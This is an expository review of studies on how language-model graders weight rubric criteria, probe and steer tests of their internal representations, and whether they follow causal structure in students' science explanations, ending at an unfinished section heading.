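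Mathew and colleagues, including Kundu and Barbosa, extended the work to newer models and a third set of essays. The models tended to give short, undeveloped essays higher marks than the human markers did, and longer essays with minor errors lower marks. When the researchers read the essays with the largest disagreements, many of the weakest were readable but brief and barely justified their claims. The models often gave these essays credit for addressing the question. They also often commented on language errors in essays that the human markers had given full marks.

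These observations fit the idea that prompted graders give less weight to development and more to errors than people do. But the models also avoided extreme marks, which could produce much of the same result. A grader that moved every human mark on a scale of 1 to 6 halfway towards 3.5 would turn a 1 into 2.25 and a 6 into 4.75. Because weak essays are usually short and strong ones long, this grader would appear to favour short essays and penalise long ones, even though it gave no separate weight to length or errors.

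The pattern was not uniform either. On question 7, the GPT and Llama models gave lower marks than the humans at most levels, including many of the lower ones. Mathew and colleagues suggest that people tolerate small errors in well-developed essays, but acknowledge in a footnote that this cannot be tested with current datasets. An evaluator could test it by correcting the errors in essays with top marks and having people and models mark both versions.

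### What eight controlled edits revealed

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. It compared trained scorers with prompted graders on 1,100 TOEFL essays, using edits based on three criteria shared by the rubrics of major English tests. For conventions, the researchers either corrected all the errors or altered half the sentences by misspelling 30% of their words, swapping 30% of their words, or breaking subject–verb agreement. For language complexity, they had GPT-4 Turbo make the vocabulary and sentence structure simpler or more complex. For organisation, they shuffled the sentences within each paragraph or across the whole essay.

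The table shows the average change in the mark on a scale of 1 to 5. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are trained scorers, and the other three models marked from a prompt without examples.

| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Spelling errors | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
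| Agreement errors | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Words swapped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More complex language | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

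The two groups of models differed most in their response to organisation. Shuffling all of an essay's sentences lowered the trained scorers' marks by no more than 0.06 and the prompted graders' marks by 0.19 to 0.42. Shuffling within paragraphs had a similar result, except that RoBERTa's marks changed about as much as Llama's. Wang and colleagues concluded that the prompted graders were closer to the rubric because they responded to all three kinds of change.

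The prompted graders nevertheless agreed much less with the human marks. GPT-4 had a QWK of 0.38, against 0.74 for BERT, so a grader can respond to the order of the sentences and still agree poorly with human markers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 400 marked essays was enough to bring its agreement close to BERT's, and the researchers report that it remained sensitive to the edits.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that prompted graders penalise errors unusually heavily. Spelling errors and swapped words lowered the marks from BERT and DeBERTa at least as much as those from any of the prompted models. BERT and DeBERTa were trained on human marks, which suggests that the TOEFL markers rewarded accurate language, or something closely tied to it. That is reasonable in an English test for non-native speakers. The human markers' tolerance of errors in the Canadian group's studies may be specific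 to school essays or to particular markers.

The drop of more than a full mark after word swaps conflicts with Singla and colleagues' finding that a BERT scorer behaved almost like a bag of words. The texts, training and edits differed, so the two results may not reflect the same weakness. DeBERTa's response to spelling errors also gives some reason to doubt that the DeBERTa models in Hemenway and Wolfe's study ignored such errors.

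A model can respond to every criterion and still give some the wrong weight. Misspelling about 15% of the words lowered GPT-4's mark by 0.80, while putting all the sentences in random order lowered it by only 0.29. Under the invented rubric, where organisation counts three times as much as conventions, that would be a serious misweighting. In this experiment it is harder to judge, because the edits were not equally strong. Wang and colleagues used measures such as error rate, sentence length and similarity of meaning to check the versions that GPT-4 Turbo produced, but they had no human marks to show how many bands each edit should lower the mark by.

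The edits to language complexity are also hard to interpret, because some markers would regard the more complex versions as worse writing. One student had written about wanting to "save up and work hard to get money". In the more complex version, this became a plan to "accumulate sufficient capital", and the store became an "emporium". GPT-4 Turbo made these versions from the corrected essays. The score changes presumably exclude the benefit of the corrections, since otherwise the essays with simpler language would probably not have lost marks. If so, Llama's increase of 1.19 is a large reward for inflated prose.

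The numerical scales also differed. The human markers had sorted the essays into low, medium and high. For the trained scorers, Wang and colleagues gave these levels values of 1, 3 and 5, then averaged the values, weighting each by the probability the scorer gave that level. A scorer that gave probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% would produce a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.2. The prompted graders produced a number directly. Small differences between the groups therefore mean little, but the difference in scale alone cannot explain why the trained scorers reacted strongly to errors and barely to the order of an essay's sentences.

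The models in this experiment are now old, so the results cannot establish how a current grader weights each feature. They do show that the prompted graders of 2024 did not mark essays simply by counting errors.

### Whether written rationales reveal the weights

Mathew and colleagues tested how well a language-model grader's explanation of its mark shows the weight it gives each criterion. They collected words that referred to each criterion, such as "organization" or "grammar", and used a language model to classify sentences containing those words as praise or criticism. They then trained a separate model to predict the grader's mark from the number of positive and negative comments about each criterion, and used SHAP to measure which comments most affected the prediction.

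More praise generally went with higher marks and more criticism with lower ones. The criteria that best predicted the mark differed between models. The next table shows each criterion's share of the total importance on ASAP question 7, with praise and criticism added together. The first column gives the weights in the rubric as Kundu and Barbosa describe it.

| Criterion | Rubric | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
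|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 40% | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| Organisation | 20% | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Style | 20% | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| Conventions | 20% | 25% | 15% | 13% |

By this rough measure, GPT-3.5 gave ideas about half their intended weight and conventions slightly more than theirs. The two newer models gave conventions less than their intended weight, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the models penalise minor errors too heavily. The claim may still hold for the other questions, or for the best essays, which have few other faults to lower the mark.

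However, these weights apply to comments, not to features of the essay. If a grader mentions spelling in every explanation, those mentions cannot account for differences between marks, even if spelling strongly affects them. The list of words may also miss some comments, and the classifier may misread others. Above all, an explanation can be consistent with a mark without describing what produced it. A model could lower a mark because of spelling but write several sentences criticising the argument, and the amount of criticism would still match the mark.

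Wang and colleagues used their edits to look for this problem. GPT-4 Turbo marked original and edited essays by school-age learners of English, then wrote feedback on organisation, language use and conventions. Three trained annotators compared the feedback on the two versions, without seeing the essays, and judged whether it revealed the edit. The feedback did so for all the essays with more complex language, 80% of those with swapped words, 72% of those with corrected errors and 68% of those with spelling errors. The rate was 48% for agreement errors, 40% for sentences shuffled within paragraphs, 32% for simpler language and 20% for sentences shuffled across the whole essay.

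There were 200 pairs across eight edits, so each percentage probably rests on about 25 pairs. Still, the feedback seldom reflected the edit that put the whole essay in random order. Wang and colleagues point out that the originals were already poorly organised, so the model criticised the organisation of both versions. That explanation is sensible, but it also shows that a rationale is poor evidence of how much a feature affects the mark, because a comment such as "The essay needs clearer organisation" can accompany a small deduction or a large one.

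Another approach is to ask the model for its criteria. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* had language models write out the analytic rubrics they used to mark students' science answers, and compared these with the human rubrics. Hua (2025) compares the written reasons of language models and human raters by measuring their similarity and clustering them. Either comparison can show that a model leaves out a criterion or adds one of its own, but not how much a criterion counts, because two markers can list the same reasons and weigh them differently.

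A rationale is more useful as a prediction to test. If a grader attributes a low mark to weak argument, the evaluator can correct only the spelling and have the essay marked again several times. If the average mark rises by more than run-to-run variation can explain, spelling affected the mark, regardless of the rationale. The evaluator can then strengthen the argument in the original essay, without correcting the spelling, and check whether the mark rises as much as the rubric requires.

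## Checking whether rubric criteria act separately inside the model

A grader with an analytic rubric might give an essay 4 for grammar, 3 for vocabulary and 2 for argument, but it may have made only one overall estimate of quality and produced three scores close to it. A teacher would still read the scores as three separate judgements and tell the student to work on argument. Researchers can edit the essay to measure how much each criterion affects the mark. With an open model, they can also examine the calculations that lead to the mark.

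### One impression or several judgements

Human markers have the same problem, known as the halo effect. Their overall impression of an essay affects their marks for separate criteria, so a marker who enjoys the argument may be generous about the grammar. The effect is hard to measure because the skills being marked are related, so even a perfect marker's grammar and vocabulary marks would tend to rise and fall together.

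In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked language models for only an overall mark on essays by learners of English. Those marks correlated strongly with human marks for individual aspects such as complexity and logic, so a grader can look accurate on every criterion without telling the criteria apart. Their stricter test compared each aspect with the same student's average. When prompted separately for each aspect, the models tended to identify a student's relative weaknesses better than a single human marker did, but relative strengths less well. Their marks must therefore have contained some information about particular aspects.

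Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a grader's marks for different criteria after adjusting statistically for the essay's quality and the grader's harshness. Marks that a model produced in a single request reflected a common impression, and asking for each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same rubrics, no model had more halo than the more halo-prone of the human markers, although a first comparison had suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people.

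### Predicting the mark from activations

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. It uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability of each possible next token. A linear probe is a regression that predicts some property of the text from the activations at one layer:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

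Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples without changing the model. If the probe predicts human marks for essays outside those examples, the activations contain information related to essay quality.

*Inside the Scorer*, by Huang, Wang and Hsieh of National Taiwan University, applied probes to 25 open base models. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots have. The study used 75 responses from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan, each with one overall mark from human markers. The team took the activations at the end of the grading prompt, where the model would write its mark. For each task and layer, they fitted a probe to all but one of the responses, predicted the mark for the one left out, and repeated this for every response.

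The table shows the results at each model's best layer. R² is the share of the variance in human marks that the predictions explained, averaged over the 25 models. The last column gives the number of models that did better than chance. The team estimated chance performance by shuffling the marks among the responses 1,000 times and then correcting for the number of layers.

| Task | Average words | Responses | R² | Models better than chance |
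|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 47 | 21 | 0.43 | 9 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 117 | 24 | 0.63 | 22 |
| Essay | 214 | 30 | 0.77 | 25 |

The probes worked better on longer tasks, but those tasks also had more responses, and the short answers had a coarser scale. The shuffling can't show which information the probes detected, because a probe that detected only length could also beat chance.

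*From Texts to Scores* (Zuo, You and colleagues, 2026) found similar information in eight language models, using two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. Linear probes could predict essay quality, and more flexible probes did little better. The information the probes found also transferred partly from one essay question to another, even where the rubrics differed. The models therefore seem to represent something like general essay quality, which would help a grader with a new question. But we would also expect a general representation if the models did not keep the criteria separate.

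Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, fitted separate probes for traits such as organisation and conventions, training them on all but one of the ASAP essay questions and testing them on the remaining one. For Qwen3-8B, the best probes had an average QWK of 0.71 for the overall mark and 0.54 for conventions. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are too favourable, because they used the test essays to choose which part of the network to probe. They also found that the activations varied along different directions for different traits, so the models may represent more than a single overall quality.

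### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the mark. Suppose a model represents each response by two numbers, h₁ for the quality of the argument and h₂ for length, and gives a mark of 1 + h₂. A probe could read the quality of the argument perfectly from h₁, but the mark would depend only on length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access.

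Something like this may happen in the BESTEP models. A probe at the last layer typically had only about two-thirds of the R² of a probe at the best layer. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the last-layer probe did worse than guessing the average mark.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read from its activations. They removed information, such as parts of speech, and checked how BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much removing it changed the predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The features that best matched the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers.

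Steering adds information instead of removing it. The researcher chooses a direction v, which is a list of amounts to add to the activations, and runs the model with

h′ = h + c × v,

where c sets the strength. In the tiny model, adding 1 to h₁ would leave the mark unchanged, while adding 1 to h₂ would raise it by 1. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that probing and steering together make a stronger test than either alone. Steering also needs a control, because any large disturbance might change the output. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), steering could make language models score unfairly or restore fair scores, while a random direction of the same size did nothing.

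### Making a direction for each criterion

BESTEP has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, task relevance, and argument relevance. Each task uses four of them. To find a direction for each criterion, Huang and colleagues took 26 responses with high marks and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each one four times, making it worse on a different criterion each time. They told the model to keep the meaning, the other criteria and the approximate length the same. For example, "What should I prepare for the training?" became "What I should prepare for the training?" in the version with worse grammar and "What shoud I prepair for the trainning." in the version with worse spelling and punctuation.

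Two trained BESTEP markers separately compared all 104 rewritten responses with the originals and named the intended criterion every time. The damage was therefore recognisable, but the rewriting may have affected other criteria as well. For example, the misspelt version of that answer also lost the capital letters at the start of later sentences, which a model might treat as a grammatical error.

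The direction for a criterion is the average activation for the original responses minus the average for the versions damaged on that criterion, scaled to a length of 1. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are partly opposite. After correction for noise, the similarity was −0.10 between grammar and argument relevance, 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, and 1.00 between grammar and spelling.

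In the emails and essays, a criterion's direction was usually more similar to the same criterion's direction in other tasks than to the directions for other criteria in the same task. In the short answers, the reverse was usually true. So the models represented the criteria partly separately, but only for longer writing.

### Steering the mark

The team then added these directions to the models' activations, at strengths from 5% to 50% of the activations' typical size, while the models marked the damaged responses. They measured how far this steering moved the expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

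Five of the six directions raised the expected mark on responses damaged on the matching criterion, by averages of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But mismatched directions raised it almost as much. For example, the vocabulary direction was almost as effective as the grammar direction on a response with damaged grammar. Overall, the matching direction raised the expected mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the matching direction's effect. Huang and colleagues had set the threshold for a meaningful advantage at 0.05 points or 10% of the effect.

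Imprecise directions may have hidden part of the difference. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction raised the mark by 0.67 points and a mismatched one by 0.61, an advantage of about 8%. Overlap between directions could also make them look interchangeable, since steering towards better grammar would partly steer towards better vocabulary too. The team removed the overlap between each pair and steered again. Compared with a random direction, the matching direction then raised the mark by 0.19 points and the mismatched one by 0.18.

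Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect. Steering in that direction raised the mark more than steering in the vocabulary direction, even when the team had damaged the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' marks may depend more on surface features than on the quality that the probes detected. That is possible, but the spelling direction came from only five short answers. The team also chose how strongly to steer, so the results can't show how much real spelling mistakes would lower a mark.

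The argument-relevance direction had no detectable effect (average −0.08 points, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.02). The models may not have used relevance in scoring, or the direction may not have captured it. Comparing the models' marks for the original and damaged essays would help distinguish these explanations.

A more basic difficulty is that the steering test measured only the overall mark, so its results are hard to apply to separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument. A grader could score grammar and vocabulary independently, each from 1 to 6, and average the two. It would give a 3 to a response with a 2 for grammar and a 4 for vocabulary. Adding one band to either criterion would raise the overall mark to 3.5, so the matching direction would have no advantage even though the criteria are separate.

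An advantage would appear if the undamaged criterion had little room to rise. That was plausible because the original responses had high marks, but the study gives no estimate of how large the advantage should have been. The small difference therefore shows that steering on a criterion does not specifically repair a weakness in it, but it is weaker evidence that the models merge the criteria. A more direct test would be to ask the models for a mark on each criterion, steer them towards better grammar, and check whether the grammar mark rises more than the others.

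### What human marks for each criterion could settle

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared effect. The models may merge criteria that are separate in the test, or they may reproduce a pattern in human marking, where marks for different criteria move together partly because of the halo effect. If the halo effect is the explanation, the models must have learned it from ordinary text, because base models have not been specifically trained to mark essays.

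The BESTEP responses had only overall human marks, so the study could not test either explanation. The team proposes collecting human marks for each criterion and calculating how strongly they correlate after noise is removed. If the human marks clearly separated grammar from vocabulary and the models' marks did not, the models would be merging the two criteria. But a strong correlation between the human marks could reflect either halo or a real link between the skills. Having people mark the damaged responses on every criterion would help to distinguish these two causes, because halo would lower the vocabulary mark of a response even if only its grammar had been damaged.

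Good data of this kind are hard to collect. Bannò and colleagues used a public set of 140 essays that 80 trained people had each marked on ten aspects. Only 12 of the 80 marked consistently enough on every aspect for the researchers to use their marks. The markers had also given each essay an overall mark first, so their overall impression may have influenced their marks for the separate aspects (a halo effect).

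Even with better human data, the result might not apply to the graders that schools use. The largest of the 25 models had about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the largest commercial models. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The models' marks also agreed poorly with human marks, with a median correlation of 0.41. Among the seven models with correlations of at least 0.6, the matching direction's advantage was still only 1.9% of its effect, but Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off after seeing the results. They suggest next testing models trained to follow instructions and models fine-tuned for scoring.

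## Testing whether the grader follows causal structure

Many science questions ask students to explain why something happened. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) studies answers to one such question. Two astronauts on a spacewalk lose radio contact. One shouts, but his colleague hears nothing. He then presses his helmet against his colleague's, and the colleague hears him faintly. Students have to explain both observations.

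A correct explanation contains two short chains of cause and effect:

There is no air between the astronauts, so sound cannot cross the gap and the colleague hears nothing. When the helmets touch, sound passes through the solid helmets, so the colleague hears a faint voice.

These chains are the causal structure of the answer. A student may mark a link with a causal word, as in "He hears nothing because there is no air", or leave it implicit, as in "There is no air. He hears nothing." A student who writes "There is no air because he hears nothing" uses a causal word but reverses cause and effect. A grader that looked for causal words instead of following the chain would give too little credit for the implicit link and too much for the reversed one.

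### Why implicit links are harder to detect

*Automatic Extraction of Causal Relations from Natural Language Texts* (Asghar, 2016) lists several kinds of causal marker: linking words and phrases such as "therefore", "since" and "because of", verbs whose meaning includes a cause (to break a cup is to cause it to break), "if … then" sentences, and adverbs such as "fatally". In "The vacuum blocks the sound", the verb "blocks" therefore marks a causal link, even without "because". An evaluator who wants to remove causal markers from an answer has to remove such verbs too.

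Even marked links can be hard for software to find, because most markers have other uses. "Since", for example, can refer to time. Asghar describes a system by Christopher Khoo that searched for markers in 1,082 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Where a linking word signalled the cause, the system found 78% of the relations that two human judges had agreed on, but only 42% of the relations it reported were correct. For causal verbs, the figures were 61% and 19%.

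An implicit causal link has no marker word, such as "because", that software can search for. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) defines implicit causality as any causal link that a reader infers without markers. To connect "There is no air" with "He hears nothing", the reader has to know that sound needs a medium such as air. A program from 1991 could connect rising warm air with the appearance of clouds only because its developers had written a rule for that case.

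Language models have enough general knowledge to do without such rules, but they still often misidentify how two pieces of text are related. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tested this on many collections of text. On one English collection, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 39.9 out of 100 when it answered immediately and 44.5 when it reasoned first. A model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 scored 48.8. On a second English collection, however, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 33.3 to 29.2. These scores show that the general task is hard for open models of this size. They don't measure how often a model misses an implicit cause, because they cover many kinds of relation, such as contrast and elaboration, and combine marked and unmarked cases.

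*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) comes closer to that question. Language models generally recognised causes better when a text used explicit causal words than when its wording only hinted at a cause. Some did much worse when the effect came before the cause, especially in the texts with weaker signals. When they were wrong, GPT-4o tended to find causal relations that weren't there, while Falcon-40B tended to miss ones that were. A grader with GPT-4o's tendency might recognise implicit links but also give students credit for links they never made.

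Some methods for recognising implicit relations, such as ConnPrompt, which *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (2026) cites, have the model fill in the missing connecting word. An evaluator could ask a grading model whether "so", "but" or "also" belongs between "There is no air" and "he hears nothing". A correct choice would show that the model can recognise the link, but not that it uses the link when it gives a mark. In the steering experiment on small open models, for example, the direction for argument relevance had no detectable effect on the overall mark. The evaluator therefore has to test the mark itself.

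### Four versions of one answer

One way to test whether a grader follows causal structure is to write four versions of an answer that state the same three facts and differ only in how they connect those facts.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Marked | There is no air in space. Because of this, the sound cannot travel. Because of this, he hears nothing. |
| Unmarked | There is no air in space. The sound cannot travel. He hears nothing. |
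| Reversed | He hears nothing. Because of this, the sound cannot travel. Because of this, there is no air in space. |
| Unconnected | There is no air in space. Also, he hears nothing. Also, the sound cannot travel. |

The marked and reversed versions contain exactly the same words, so a scorer that ignored word order would give them the same mark, although one is correct and the other is absurd. The repeated "because of this" is clumsy but less ambiguous than "so", which can also introduce a conclusion. For example, "He hears nothing, so there is no air" could be a sensible inference from evidence rather than a claim that hearing nothing removed the air.

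Suppose the rubric gives 2 marks for a correct explanation, 1 for relevant facts without an explanation and 0 for a wrong explanation. The table shows the marks that four simple graders would give.

| What the grader responds to | Marked | Unmarked | Reversed | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal structure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal markers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Facts only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
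| Any link that it can infer itself | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the unconnected version can identify the last of these graders, which scores the other three versions correctly. This grader would give full marks to a student who had memorised some facts but could not say how they fit together.

A real grader will probably fall somewhere between these patterns. Suppose the evaluator makes four versions of each of 50 answers, and the average marks are 1.8 for the marked versions, 1.4 for the unmarked, 1.3 for the reversed and 1.2 for the unconnected. Removing the markers lowered the average by 0.4 marks when it should have had no effect. Reversing the causes lowered it by 0.5 instead of 2. The unmarked versions averaged only 0.2 more than the unconnected ones, when the difference should have been 1. With the run-to-run error of 0.4 from earlier examples, each difference has a 95% margin of about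 ±0.16, so all three are probably real. This grader responds to causal structure, but far too weakly, and it gives too much weight to the markers.

Human markers should mark the versions too. Problems are most likely with the unconnected version, because a physics teacher knows how the facts fit together and may assume the student does too. If the markers give it 2, either the rubric does not require students to state the connection or the version is a poor test. They should also confirm that the unmarked version deserves full marks, because some rubrics reward clear connections between ideas. In an English test, deducting marks for missing connectives could be fair.

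Another useful version puts the effect first and leaves out causal connectives such as "because": "He hears nothing. The sound cannot travel. There is no air in space." A reader who knows some physics will still infer the right direction. Some models recognised causes less well in this order, so the mark might fall even though the explanation is the same. Shuffling sentences barely changed trained scorers' marks and somewhat lowered prompted graders' marks, but it is a poor test of causal reading because a short answer without connectives can keep its causal structure when shuffled.

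### Removing a link from the chain

A student may also leave out a step of the explanation. The answer about the helmets could read:

> The helmets touch. Because of this, the sound passes through the solid helmets. Because of this, he hears a faint voice.

The evaluator deletes the middle sentence, leaving "The helmets touch. Because of this, he hears a faint voice." The shortened answer is true and still has a causal marker, but it only restates the question and no longer explains how the sound got through. Under the invented rubric, the mark should fall from 2 to 1.

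Deleting a sentence also shortens the answer, so the evaluator needs to check whether length alone explains a lower mark. They can add a sentence that plays no part in the explanation, such as "The older astronaut is holding on to his colleague", then make two copies of the answer, deleting the added sentence from one and the middle link of the explanation from the other. If both deletions lower the mark equally, the grader is probably responding to length. If neither lowers it, the grader may be supplying the missing link itself.

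*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that language models were much worse at reconstructing causal relations when the text did not mention many of the events involved. A grader may still fill such a gap, because it usually has the question and the rubric, which may include the missing step. Deng and colleagues found that their grader credited a one-word answer with an explanation apparently taken from the question and the reference answer.

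Filling gaps is useful in other applications of causal extraction. According to Asghar, Selfridge argued in 1989 that a good system should infer the unmentioned steps between a cause and its effect. A system that collects medical knowledge from articles should probably do this, but an essay grader that did so would give students marks for steps they left out.

### Physics answers in weaker language

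A brief search found no published experiment that changed only the causal markers in students' answers and had a language-model grader mark both versions. The study by Feser and Tschisgale is the closest evidence on explanations of this kind. It used 116 answers to the spacewalk question by Grade 9 students in Hamburg, and the answers averaged 35 words. A physics education expert had scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for language quality. The language score covered vocabulary, sentence structure and cohesion, but not spelling or punctuation. A second expert marked about a third of the answers and agreed closely with the first on both scores.

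Eleven automated scorers then marked the students' understanding. Nine were trained, each combining one of three ways of turning text into numbers with one of three methods of predicting a mark from those numbers. The other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which received the expert's scoring scheme in a prompt and marked each answer ten times. The table compares the scorers' marks with the expert's.

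| Scorer | Same mark | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained scorers (range) | 67–78% | 6–15% | 12–19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 15% | 11% |

To find out whether weak language made a low mark more likely, Feser and Tschisgale fitted a regression for each scorer:

log(P(too low) / P(same mark)) = b₀ + b₁L + b₂U,

where L is the language score and U is the expert's mark for understanding. The equation includes U because the scale limits the possible errors. No scorer can give too low a mark to an answer that deserves 0, or too high a mark to one that deserves 2. A second equation of the same form dealt with marks that were too high.

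All eleven scorers gave more marks that were too low when the language was weaker. A one-point drop in the language score multiplied the odds of such a mark by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the scorer. If an answer had a 10% chance of getting too low a mark, that drop would raise the chance to between 13% and 30%. Five of the eleven results were statistically significant, and two more narrowly missed the usual threshold. Only two scorers, both of which used a language model specialised for science education, gave more marks that were too high when the language was better.

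Results in the same direction from eleven scorers are weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because all the scorers marked the same 116 answers and were compared with the same expert marks. Each trained scorer gave too low a mark to only 7 to 17 answers, so the individual estimates are rough. The word "systematically" in the paper's title is a little strong for this evidence, although the results for the two language models account for variation between their ten runs.

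The study also cannot isolate the effect of causal markers. An answer could lose language points because it used "stuff" instead of "air", because its sentences were muddled, or because it did not connect its ideas. Only the last resembles the difference between the marked and unmarked versions.

The regression also does not prove that language caused the low marks. Language and understanding were moderately correlated (0.50), and understanding was scored on only three points, so the language score may reflect differences in understanding that the scale misses. Length did the same for argument quality in the earlier regression example. The expert may also have been generous to students who struggled to express themselves. Feser and Tschisgale call for experiments that change the language while keeping understanding constant, and the marked and unmarked versions would do this for one feature.

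### Long wrong explanations and short correct ones

A study of Chinese science answers is in some ways a better comparison, because it looked at the complexity of the reasoning. In *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese*, Yang, Latif and colleagues (2025) collected 7,626 explanations from 1,593 students in Beijing, who answered seven questions such as why ink spreads faster in hot water. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 to score the explanations, using about 80% for training and the rest for testing. Each explanation got an overall mark of 0 or 1, and the models agreed with humans on that mark for 80% to 94% of explanations, depending on the question.

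The researchers also sorted the answers by complexity of reasoning. Low-level answers only described or summarised what happened, or gave a simple, observable cause. High-level answers, which could still be wrong, built a chain or explained a mechanism using theories or processes that can't be observed.

The models were more likely to give undeserved marks to complex wrong answers than to simple ones. One question asked why hot water in a sealed flask starts to boil again when someone puts ice on the flask. The table shows the model's marks for the 97 test answers that humans had marked 0.

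| Complexity | Answers | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Medium | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| High | 32 | 21 | 11 |

On one question, the model accepted about a third of the most complex wrong answers and none of the simplest. On all seven questions, the overall marks for answers that deserved a 0 tended to be less accurate when the answers were more complex, with an average correlation of −0.35 between complexity and accuracy.

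Among answers that deserved a 1, those with more complex reasoning were marked slightly more accurately, so the models were a little more likely to mark down a correct answer if its reasoning was simple. This tendency was much weaker, with an average correlation of only 0.07 for the overall mark and 0.17 for judgments of whether the answer's reasoning was consistent.

Yang, Latif and colleagues then read the answers to look for differences in language. Answers that deserved a 0 averaged 20 Chinese characters when the models marked them correctly and 40 when they marked them too high. Answers that deserved a 1 averaged 46 characters when marked correctly and 26 when marked too low. The models seem to have given higher marks to long explanations with technical terms, whether or not the explanations were right. One answer about ink that was marked too high correctly connected temperature with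 the movement of molecules, but added the misconception that internal energy turned into kinetic energy and was released.

Concise causal reasoning therefore lost marks in some cases, but the study does not show that missing markers were the reason. One example of a correct answer at risk of too low a mark was that a coil would resist a falling magnet "because of energy conservation". It had a marker and named the right principle, but it was short, lacked technical vocabulary and did not explain the mechanism. The researchers describe their language analysis as exploratory, and it did not compare answers of equal length.

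They also suggest that Chinese students often leave their reasoning implicit, and that this may help explain why the models were less accurate than similar ones for English. The students, questions and markers also differed, so the comparison cannot show what caused the gap. The claim that automated graders overlook causes that a student only implies is plausible and fits both studies, but it remains untested. The Chinese results better support the opposite worry, that a long and technical explanation can earn credit when it is wrong.

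### Marking the quality of reasoning

A school could instead ask the grader to judge reasoning as a separate skill. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues tried this in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, using 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained people and several models rated each essay on six skills, with five levels for each. The skills included drawing conclusions, using counterarguments and avoiding logical fallacies.

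The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.49 with instructions alone and 0.54 when the prompt also included marked examples. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.61, just above the 0.60 minimum the team had set for its human markers.

The fine-tuned Llama did poorly on logic, though the overall figure doesn't show it. The model placed 61% of essays at the right level for drawing conclusions and 50% for avoiding fallacies. Giving every essay the most common level would have been right for 60% and 46% of essays, respectively. For evaluating the strength of evidence, the model did give every essay the most common level. This was right nearly four times in five, but the model's alpha was only 0.23.

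These skills are broader than following a causal chain, and the task was hard for people too. Neither the markers nor the models had the essay questions or the source texts that some students had used. Still, Peczuh and colleagues show that putting a reasoning criterion in a rubric does not ensure that the score measures reasoning. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points when the detailed descriptions of the levels were left out of its prompt, so it had learned most of what it used from the marked essays.

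### Scoring the causal chain itself

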